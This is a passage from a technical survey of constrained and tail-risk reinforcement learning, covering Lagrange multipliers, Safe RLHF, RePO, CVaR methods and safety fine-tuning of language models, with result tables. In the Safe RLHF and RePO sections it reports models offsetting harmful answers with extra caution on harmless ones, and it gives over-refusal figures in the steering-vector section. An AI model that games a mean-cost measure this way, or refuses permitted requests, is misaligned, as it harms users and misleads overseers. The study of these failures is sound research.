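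They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. A larger K_I removed the oscillations but lowered returns, because λ swung between extremes and interrupted learning. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations in cost and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in the case they show.

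The relative scale of reward and cost also causes trouble. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the right λ rises tenfold, and settings that worked before become ten times too weak. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to its own, so that reward and cost always have equal influence at λ = 1. Learning curves were then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. Rescaling does not help when the two gradients point in conflicting directions.

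The advantage of PID control may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. On one driving task, the PID runs had a mean cost of 13.7 and a 99th percentile of 83. Training without a constraint gave a higher mean, 19.9, but a lower 99th percentile, 68. A smoother multiplier evidently does not protect against the worst episodes. A constraint on CVaR brought the 99th percentile down to 39.

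### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. Crowdworkers ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when a single ranking covered both.

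The reward model was trained only on the helpfulness rankings. Rankings alone were not enough for the cost model, because they determine only the differences between scores, and a budget requires a fixed zero point. Dai and colleagues therefore used the safety labels to train the cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

Their first formulation required a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt, which is a worst-case constraint. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the mean cost instead and added a constant that lets the developer make the constraint stricter. During training, they adjusted λ using a moving average of the cost.

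"Safe RLHF" applied three rounds of labelling and training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new prompts that drew harmful responses. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model much more helpful than the original. This result comes from a 2023 model in single-turn conversations, and the multiplier was only one of many factors in those three rounds.

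A narrower experiment compared the moving λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In the ideal case, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would do just as well. The grid may therefore have been too coarse, or adjusting λ during training may itself help, but the experiment doesn't show which.

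Later papers extend the scheme to new settings. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates, including the division by 1 + λ, to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and trades reward against cost during text generation.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out a flaw in constraining the mean cost. Suppose a model gives two responses, with costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, yet the second response is unsafe. The paper uses the term "safety compensation" for this effect, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones.

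The flaw is worse here than in the robot tasks, where a cost cannot go below zero and a clean episode can only leave its share of the budget unused. The scores from a cost model trained on rankings have no lower limit. A language model can therefore offset a harmful answer by making an already harmless one more guarded. Over-refusal and harm can then both increase while the mean cost stays within budget.

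Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), penalises only the positive part of each response's cost:

maximise E[R] − λE[max(C, 0)].

The objective also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The pair above now has an average cost penalty of 2.5, and more caution on the first response cannot reduce it. This average is zero only if responses are safe with probability one, so if λ could grow without limit, the objective would enforce the worst-case constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up. The cost penalty also has the same form as the excess term in the formula for CVaR, with the threshold fixed at zero instead of at a quantile of the costs.

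In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose mean cost was already below zero, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the mean constraint did not improve safety further, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains directly on preferences for safety and helpfulness, one after the other. The starting models were Alpaca-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama3.2-3B.

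| Model and method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, at the start | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, at the start | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
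| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B shows compensation clearly, with a mean cost nearly 7 below the limit even though almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe responses on both models and according to both judges. The cost model probably overstates the safety of every method trained against it. GPT-4, judging a mostly different set of prompts, still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. The main comparison does not measure over-refusal separately, though mean reward did not fall.

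### A multiplier that can only rise

RePO raises λ in every round by a multiple of the average positive cost, which is never negative, so λ never decreases. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and call λ a penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier. They think strong duality very likely fails for such a strict constraint because no policy can have an average positive cost below zero, which violates Slater's condition.

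In Safe RLHF, a multiplier that can only increase would eventually outweigh helpfulness, because the division by 1 + λ applies to the whole batch. RePO avoids this by splitting each batch. Safe responses contribute their full reward gradient whatever λ is, and only unsafe responses use (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ). When λ is large, the model learns helpfulness from the safe responses and harm reduction from the unsafe ones, which seems sensible.

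The split also limits how strict RePO can be. Leaving aside two fixed scale factors, the weight on an unsafe response's cost never exceeds 1, which is the weight on a safe response's reward, however large λ grows. Raising λ from 9 to 99 moves the cost weight only from 0.90 to 0.99. The theorem that RePO's objective is equivalent to safety on every response needs a penalty that can grow without bound, but the practical algorithm's penalty is bounded. The update can therefore still favour a change that makes many safe responses more helpful and a few responses harmful.

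λ also keeps rising if the cost model mistakenly gives positive scores to some harmless responses, even if the language model is perfectly safe. Peng and colleagues cap λ, so in a long training run it is likely to end at the cap the developer chose. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO applies a fixed penalty.

### A fixed penalty on the mean

Pandit and colleagues choose a fixed penalty from the start and apply it to the mean cost:

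maximise E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0).

The penalty is zero within the budget and proportional to any excess above it. This cut-off makes the result much less sensitive to the choice of λ. In the robot example, an ordinary Lagrangian with λ fixed at 0.2 selects the slow policy and leaves 15 units of the budget unused. With the cut-off, any λ above 0.1, including 0.2, selects the optimal mixture.

They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward, the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε and gets at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. The constrained optimum incurs no penalty, so a policy that beats it must gain at least as much reward as it loses in penalty. That gain is at most the range of the rewards, so the excess over the budget is at most that range divided by λ. (If rewards run from −R_max to R_max, the range is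 2R_max and this argument only bounds the excess by 2ε.) In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without knowing R_max, and nobody can check that training has found the best policy, so the theorem supports the design more than it guarantees the bound for any particular model.

They reject enforcement on each response because it would need a pointwise worst-case constraint and so lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". This objection is fair against minimising the single largest cost, but weaker against RePO, which averages the violations. The concern about errors in the cost model also applies to RePO, since each false alarm brings a penalty that nothing can offset.

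Pandit and colleagues give evidence that false alarms are common. In one of their examples, the Safe RLHF cost model classified a response as unsafe even though it said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith. They attribute such errors to the training data and to the model's sensitivity to keywords. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one harmless answer above another can push the lower-ranked answer's score past the threshold for unsafe.

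Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model, a classifier, on safe and unsafe labels, and its scores fall between 0 and 1. That range may matter more for safety compensation than the form of the penalty does. If harmless responses score near 0 and harmful ones near 1, the mean is close to the share of harmful responses. The pair with costs of −10 and +5 would become roughly 0 and 1, and its mean of 0.5 would exceed any reasonable budget. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, but both the cost model and the penalty had changed, so we can't tell from this figure which change helped.

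### Confidence margins and preference data

A measured mean can also be wrong by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two stages. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, requires

mean cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ,

where K depends on the sample sizes and on δ, the acceptable probability of returning an unsafe model. The program then computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost from prompts it had set aside. If the bound is over the limit, it returns no model at all.

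The method is guaranteed to have at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true mean cost is over the limit. This guarantee holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which attackers' prompts will not. It also allows low-cost responses to offset high-cost ones. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the bound is only about 2% of a standard deviation above the mean. A model with half its responses at a cost of −10 and half at +5 would have a bound of about −2.35 and pass a limit of zero. The training constraint is stricter, because K also reflects the small batches. With batches of 64, K would be about 0.7, and the same model would be well over the limit.

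In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no unsafe models in 30 trials would be about 4%. In another test, with one trial per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues later argued in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that even a high-confidence bound on the mean cost neglects the tail, so they constrain the whole cost distribution instead.

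Other researchers kept the mean constraint and tried to reduce the computation it requires. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This works because, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). A policy's probabilities therefore show which reward it is optimal for. DPO is hard to use here because people have ranked responses by helpfulness and by harm, but never by reward minus λ times cost.

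Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get round this by first training a model π_r on the helpfulness pairs with ordinary DPO. They then train the final model π on the harm pairs. For a pair with a more harmful response y⁺ and a less harmful one y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( (β/λ) × [log(π_r(y⁺)/π(y⁺)) − log(π_r(y⁻)/π(y⁻))] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as π makes the harmful response less likely, relative to π_r, than the harmless one. A larger λ requires a wider gap to fit the same preferences. The program alternates this step with updates to λ. It trains two models where Safe RLHF trains three (a reward model, a cost model and the language model), and it comes with bounds on both the lost reward and the constraint violation.

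The same formula for the best policy can be used to avoid adjusting λ during training. Substituting it into the Lagrangian, with a budget of zero, leaves β times the average over prompts of the log of the reference model's expected value of exp((r − λc)/β). This log-sum-exp is convex in the single number λ, so a program can minimise it before fine-tuning starts. Huang and colleagues took this route in 2024, according to Du and colleagues. It removes the oscillation, but any error in estimating that expectation causes an error in λ.

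### Usefulness as the constraint

Safety can also be the objective and usefulness the constraint. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) takes this approach with steering vectors, which are directions that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Even a vector for a harmless trait can weaken refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%.

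Li and Kasneci search for one direction to remove from the steering vector so that the model refuses harmful requests again. They constrain the search so that the vector's intended effect stays close to the original and refusals of harmless requests don't increase. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which rises while the constraint is violated and falls otherwise. The corrected vectors lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B to 15.7%, below its level without steering.

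They then removed the constraints one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, using a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). All figures are changes relative to the model without steering.

| Version | Attack success, points | Over-refusal, points | Steering effect, on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.35 | −1.80 | +1.68 |
| Both constraints | +1.57 | −1.80 | +1.75 |
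| No over-refusal constraint | +0.21 | +13.20 | +1.50 |
| No effect constraint | −0.67 | +9.80 | −1.34 |
| Neither constraint | −0.70 | +50.43 | −4.15 |

Dropping both constraints lowered attack success by 2.3 points but raised over-refusal by 52 points. An optimiser whose objective covers only safety will make such a trade, however poor it is. The comparison only tests the constraints against no constraints, so it does not show that self-adjusting multipliers outperform well-chosen fixed weights. The multipliers' practical advantage was that Li and Kasneci did not have to tune two weights for every vector and strength.

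### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 uses neither a budget nor a multiplier. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for helpfulness h and for safety s, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to

r = h × s.

With the product h × s, a severe violation (s = 0) scores zero however helpful it is. With a sum such as h − λ(1 − s), a fully helpful violation scores 1 − λ, which is higher than the score of a safe answer with h = 0.2 whenever λ is below 0.8. The product needs no such weight because h and s themselves determine the trade-off. A small gain in safety raises the product h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, so safety counts for more as a response becomes more helpful or less safe.

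Under the product, a refusal with no helpfulness earns zero, the same as the worst violation, so the reward doesn't favor the refusal. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by also giving credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or offering a safe alternative. The product can still favor a mild violation over a safe answer. A complete answer with s = 0.6 earns 0.6, more than a fully safe answer with h = 0.5. In the sum, any λ above 1.25 would reverse that order.

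The product also does not limit how often violations happen. A model with h = 0.9 on every response and a severe violation in a tenth of them averages 0.81, while a model that is always safe with h = 0.75 averages 0.75. Training would favour the first model, which a 5% limit on violations would rule out. Because r never goes below zero, a violation can take away at most the reward the model would otherwise have earned on that response.

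Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures were also milder, with a third fewer responses in the lowest safety category. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the earlier o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. The matched experiment also changed the example responses used before reinforcement learning, so its results show the effect of the whole method. A direct test would train one model on the product of the two scores and another on a constrained sum of them.

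## Tail-risk constraints in reinforcement learning

A limit on average cost does not limit how bad the worst episodes can be. The developer can instead limit CVaR, the average over the worst α share of cases. One approach uses CVaR as the objective, training the program to maximise the average return of the worst α share of episodes. Another keeps reward and cost separate and requires the CVaR of the cost to stay within a set limit. Both approaches need information about episodes that are rare by definition, and much of the research is about getting it efficiently.

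### Learning only from the worst episodes

An ordinary policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions in each one more or less likely according to its return. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted this to CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014). Their estimate of the gradient, as Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is

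(1/αN) × the sum, over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q, of (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log π(actions in episode i).

Here N is the number of episodes in the batch, Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the return that separates the worst α share from the rest. The factor Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely. Good episodes have no direct influence on the update.

At α = 0.05, the method discards 95% of episodes, so a batch of 400 leaves 20 to learn from. It would have to run twenty times as many episodes to base each update on the same number as an average-case method uses.

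CVaR also means that an action can't be judged only by the rewards still to come. Whether an episode ends up in the tail depends on its total return, so the best action can depend on the rewards already received. A gamble that is reasonable for an agent with a high running total can be reckless for one with a low total. Some methods therefore add the running total to the state. With the threshold fixed at y, the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of zero until the last step, when the agent loses max(y − total, 0). This sparse reward is hard to learn from, and many practical methods instead use policies that depend only on the current state, without the running total.

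### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues show that discarding good episodes can stop learning altogether. In the Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard imposes an exponentially distributed penalty averaging 32 points. The expected penalty on the short path is 6.4 points, so this path has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of trips along it, the penalty averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR.

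Standard CVaR training never learned to take the long path. Early in training, up to 90% of the episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of these scored −32. When more than an α share of episodes tie for the worst return, Rᵢ equals q for every episode in the tail and the gradient is zero. The agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of these ranked among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

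They also show that if a share β of episodes ties for the worst return, with β larger than α, the probability of ever getting a useful gradient in n further steps is at most n × exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the batch size. With a quarter of the episodes tied, α = 0.05 and batches of 400, this probability is below one in ten million even over a million steps. Larger batches reduce it further because they are less likely to contain, by chance, so few tied episodes that the tail includes other episodes.

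### Putting average-case information back

All the remedies let the optimiser learn from more than the worst episodes. Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 1, which is the ordinary average, and lower α to its target over the first 80% of the steps. This schedule alone failed in the maze. The agent encountered the long path early in training, when the objective still favoured the short one, and it settled on the short path before α had fallen far enough to change that.

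The method worked once they also changed which episodes the agent trained on. A bad return can come from bad luck or bad actions, and a cautious agent should prepare for the bad luck while still learning from good actions. Their sampler draws difficult conditions more often, such as a guard who is present more often and charges more, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. With both changes, the agent learned to take the long path. In a driving game with α = 0.01, the combination cut the CVaR of the cost by 28%, whereas standard CVaR training had a worse tail than a policy trained only for the average. This approach requires the developer to control the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

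Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, need no such control. They build the policy from a risk-neutral part πⁿ, trained for average return on all the stored episodes, and an adjustable part π′:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s).

The weight w(s) depends on the state, so the agent can be cautious in some states and risk-neutral in others. In the paper's version of the maze, the cautious route differs from the risk-neutral one only near the start, and w was high only there. The risk-neutral part also gets the agent to the target from the beginning of training, so the runs no longer all fail with the same return. The mixture learned cautious behaviour on two simulated robots where standard CVaR training learned nothing useful.

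The mixture policy depends on caution being necessary in only a few states. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a lunar lander task where landing on the right earned a highly variable bonus averaging 70 points. The risk-neutral and cautious policies behave in opposite ways in this task, and the mixture converged to the risk-neutral one.

Their remedy keeps every episode but caps its return R at C, so training maximises the average of min(R, C). Since min(R, C) = C − max(C − R, 0), this is the standard formula for CVaR with the threshold held fixed. If C is the value at risk of the best possible CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR. An episode that reaches the target now scores better than one that fails, and the agent gets no extra credit for lucky returns above the cap.

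In a version of the Guarded Maze with continuous positions, all six runs with return capping found the CVaR-optimal path, while all six with the original CVaR gradient failed. Mead and colleagues also built a stronger baseline by applying PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to only the worst episodes. Two of its six runs found the CVaR-optimal path, one learned the short path, and three never learned to reach the target.

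The right cap is unknown in advance, so the program estimates it from recent episodes and the developer sets a floor under it. Results in the mazes were very sensitive to this floor. Training settled on the short path when the floor was set to the theoretically correct value, but a much lower floor worked. In the lunar lander, the floor that worked came from a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train. The equivalence proof is about the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it.

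Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels below α. A program can learn quantiles step by step, much as it learns ordinary value functions, so it can use all the data. Their objective is a weighted sum of CVaR and that average. Because the two are equal, the weight changes how the program estimates the gradient but not what it optimizes.

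Luo and Delage did ten training runs per task, each with its own random seed, and used only 20 episodes per update. At the maze's α of 0.1, the standard method would learn from two of those episodes. The new method reliably found the cautious path, while return capping failed to find it in some runs. In a lunar lander without the 70-point bonus, only the new method came close to always landing on the safe side. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start.

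### Critics that predict the tail of future cost

All these methods include harm in the return. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) instead made CVaR a constraint, and used importance sampling to estimate the tail faster. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) needed fewer full episodes because it trained a critic to predict the whole distribution of future return and computed CVaR directly from that distribution.

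Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to cost. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. WCSAC adds a critic that predicts the mean μ and variance v of the future cost after taking action a in state s. If that cost is normally distributed,

CVaR at level α = μ + k√v, where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α.

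Here φ and Φ are the density and distribution functions of the standard normal distribution, and k is about 1.755 at α = 0.1. The policy maximises predicted reward minus λ times this tail estimate. The critic trains on every stored step.

Assuming that costs are normally distributed works poorly for rare disasters. A policy with no cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula for a normal distribution gives a CVaR (the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes) of about 63, but the true value is 100.

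A later version of WCSAC predicts quantiles of the cost instead. It trains the 0.9 quantile prediction with a loss that counts an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is the value that the cost exceeds one time in ten. Each training target is the current step's cost plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Averaging the highest quantiles gives CVaR without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

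A critic's error in estimating CVaR can be much larger than its average error across the distribution. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the critic's root-mean-square error over all quantiles is δ, its error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. That is about 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and 10δ at α = 0.01. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the error lies in the tail, but the tail is also where the critic has the fewest examples.

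*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives an early reason to doubt that weighting the tail always helps. Its experiments ran WCSAC at α = 0.9 because this setting had done best on both reward and cost. At α = 0.9, the formula for a normal distribution adds only about a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean.

### A multiplier driven by measured tail cost

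WCSAC also uses the critic's estimate to adjust the multiplier λ. Keswani and colleagues object that a critic which underestimates the tail early in training will then keep the penalty too low. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, still uses a quantile critic to choose actions, but it sets λ from the costs of recent complete episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR of recent episode costs − d)),

where η is a step size. The CVaR of a set of costs is never below their mean, so λ rises faster and falls more slowly than it would in a mean-cost method. The rule is the same as an ordinary multiplier update with a budget that shrinks by the gap between the tail and the mean.

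SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten simulated tasks (tied on one of them), with competitive returns. But Keswani and colleagues trained it on the worst 50% of outcomes, a mild form of tail weighting, and their main results do not include a tail measure. When they varied α, lower values reduced the mean cost with little loss of return, while with α = 1, the plain average, the mean cost often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. A smaller budget for mean cost might have had the same effect as lowering α, but they did not test one.

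Their proofs include the inequality that, if costs cannot be negative, CVaR at level α is at most the mean divided by α. CVaR reaches this limit when the whole cost falls in the worst α share of episodes. A mean cost of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth of episodes to average as much as 250.

### Stricter constraints on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming ran the most direct test. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is no more than the budget of 25. The five standard mean-cost algorithms had exceeded this limit by a factor of at least 4.4, so Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter families of constraint on two of the three navigation tasks, in 38 training runs.

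| Constraint family | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The policy seeks reward where the way looks clear and avoids violations elsewhere | 13 |
| Budget as state | The agent observes how much of its budget remains, and a penalty replaces its reward once it has overspent | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | λ responds to the tail of the last ten episodes, while the critic still predicts mean cost | 12 |
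| Quantile critic | A critic with 32 quantiles penalises the predicted tail of each action, and λ follows the measured tail | 9 |

None of the policies measured became tail-safe. On PointGoal1, where a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons, the two families tested had returns near zero and tail costs between 200 and 420.

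The robot remained very unsafe even after giving up on its task, which is odd. Tetteh and Fleming plotted navigation episodes for another algorithm, and in those with the most violations, the violations built up over long stretches, as they would if the robot had stopped inside a hazard. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to pass, so a penalty on dangerous states also penalises the task, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

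Some of the failure may also come from the implementations. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so the multiplier is very noisy. Keswani and colleagues also report a WCSAC policy on PointGoal1 with a mean cost of 3.17 and a return of 5.5. By their inequality, the cost of its worst tenth of episodes can average at most about 32. That is still over budget, and the return is about a fifth of what an agent can get by ignoring the budget. But 32 is far below 130, so the floor that Tetteh and Fleming found is probably not a property of the task.

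### Safe tails in locomotion

Results were very different on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body moves forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. For these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming assembled OQ-SAC, an algorithm whose cost critics predict 16 quantiles and which penalises the average of the worst four. While collecting data, it also nudges actions towards those that might have high reward and low cost. It was tail-safe on every seed in three of the tasks and on four of five seeds in the fourth, Walker2d, where the remaining seed had a tail of 28.3.

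They then ran ablations of OQ-SAC on two tasks. One variant penalised the mean cost (the average of all 16 quantiles), and another omitted the exploratory nudge.

| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah tail | Hopper return | Hopper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier, mean budget 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC with a multiplier, smaller mean budget | 1,693 | within 25 | 1,000 | within 25 |
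| WCSAC with the normal formula | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 180 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC, no exploratory nudge | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

The variant that penalised only the mean was tail-safe on every seed of both tasks, and the table shows no benefit from the tail penalty. The table also does not show that the mean penalty is better, because the variant's higher return on Hopper is well within the variation between seeds, and the full method had half as much training on HalfCheetah.

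The inequality for non-negative costs explains how a mean penalty can do this. These runs used fixed multipliers of 25 and 30, large enough to remove nearly all the cost. On Hopper, OQ-SAC's mean cost was 0.1, so its tail cost could be at most 1.0, which is the value Tetteh and Fleming measured.

The results with smaller mean budgets suggest the same conclusion, though each comes from one seed. SAC became tail-safe with a training budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. PPO with a multiplier became tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5, with a return of 1,319, but no tested budget made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah. On the other two locomotion tasks, SAC was tail-safe with the ordinary budget of 25.

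WCSAC's uneven results are hard to interpret. On Ant, a four-legged body, Tetteh and Fleming found it tail-safe but with a return of −683, while Keswani and colleagues got a return of 2,846. Tetteh and Fleming used the normal-distribution formula and a fixed multiplier of 5, whereas Keswani and colleagues used the quantile version with a multiplier that adjusts itself. The gap between these two versions of WCSAC is larger than most of the gaps between different methods.

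Tetteh and Fleming chose a fixed multiplier after a comparison on Ant. With a multiplier that reacted to cost, one run reached a return of 2,715 during training, but its final policy had a return of −628 and a tail of 6.1. Three runs with a fixed multiplier had an average return of 2,656 and a tail of 0.9. One unstable run is weak evidence against reactive multipliers in general, and Tetteh and Fleming do not claim otherwise. SL-SAC, whose multiplier reacts to tail cost, did well on the same task.

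### Why locomotion was easier

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a method can control the tail only if its policy often produces episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all the HalfCheetah episodes they examined and in 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes, with high returns in both. On PointGoal2, a harder navigation task, its safe episodes had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

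Part of this is true by definition. If the ten worst of 100 episodes average no more than the budget of 25, at least one of the ten must be within budget, and so must the other 90. Every tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe episodes in 100. The claim about return, that safe and successful behaviour rarely coincide in some tasks, is plausible but doesn't follow from the definition. The evidence for it comes from trained policies, which would show the same pattern if good safe behaviour existed but the training method had failed to find it.

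In their single-seed PointGoal1 runs with different numbers of hazards, the share of safe episodes fell as the tail grew, from 90% with one hazard to 62% with four and 34% with eight, while the return held steady. With sixteen hazards, the return dropped from about 27 to 6.8 and the tail reached 397. The run with two hazards had 94% safe episodes but still had a tail of 116, because its six unsafe episodes each had a cost of roughly 180 to 190. No setting was tail-safe, so the runs do not show a transition from failure to success.

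The tasks with a safe tail were all locomotion tasks and those without one were all navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Most of the main results are based on three seeds, and each tail estimate is based on ten episodes.

### A tail term or a smaller mean budget

A developer can always get a tail guarantee from a mean budget. Since the tail is at most the mean divided by α, a mean cost of at most αd keeps the tail within d. If the tail budget is 25 for the worst tenth of episodes, the mean budget is 2.5. But this also excludes harmless policies. For example, a policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has a tail of 20, which is within the tail budget, but its mean is eight times the mean budget.

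The Guarded Maze shows that the tail and mean constraints are the same when every episode outside the tail costs nothing. Suppose the guard's payment is treated as a separate cost and the agent takes the short path in only some episodes. Halving the number of short trips halves the mean cost from 6.4 to 3.2, but lowers the average over the worst 5% of episodes only from 76 to about 54. To bring that average down to 25, the agent must take the short path in only about one in five episodes. Every episode outside the worst 5% then costs nothing, so the mean cost is αd = 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, and a tail budget of 25 permits the same share of short trips as a mean budget of 1.25.

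A tail term can therefore be worth the extra data it needs only in tasks where it makes sense to accept some cost in ordinary episodes. The locomotion tasks do not test this, because the agents could do well there at almost no cost, and neither approach worked in the navigation tasks. A fair test would use a task that meets this condition, adjust both budgets until the returns match, and then compare the tails.

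On this evidence, it is probably best to lower the mean budget first and measure the tail over complete episodes. This changes one number and keeps all the data. If the return collapses before the tail comes within budget, a tail term is worth trying, although Tetteh and Fleming's navigation runs suggest it may fail in the same way.

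## Tail-risk objectives in language-model fine-tuning

A language model can produce a harmful response because the prompt tends to elicit one or because of chance. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response in one sample and a harmful one in another. "The worst α share of cases" can therefore mean the worst prompts, the worst responses to each prompt, or the worst responses pooled across all prompts.

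### Three tails

Suppose one prompt in ten is hard, and half the responses to hard prompts have a cost of 10. On easy prompts, one response in a hundred has a cost of 10. All other responses have a cost of 0. The table gives the tail cost at α = 0.1 under each definition, before and after two possible improvements.

| Model | Worst tenth of prompts | Worst tenth of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | Worst tenth of all responses |
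|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| No failures on easy prompts | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
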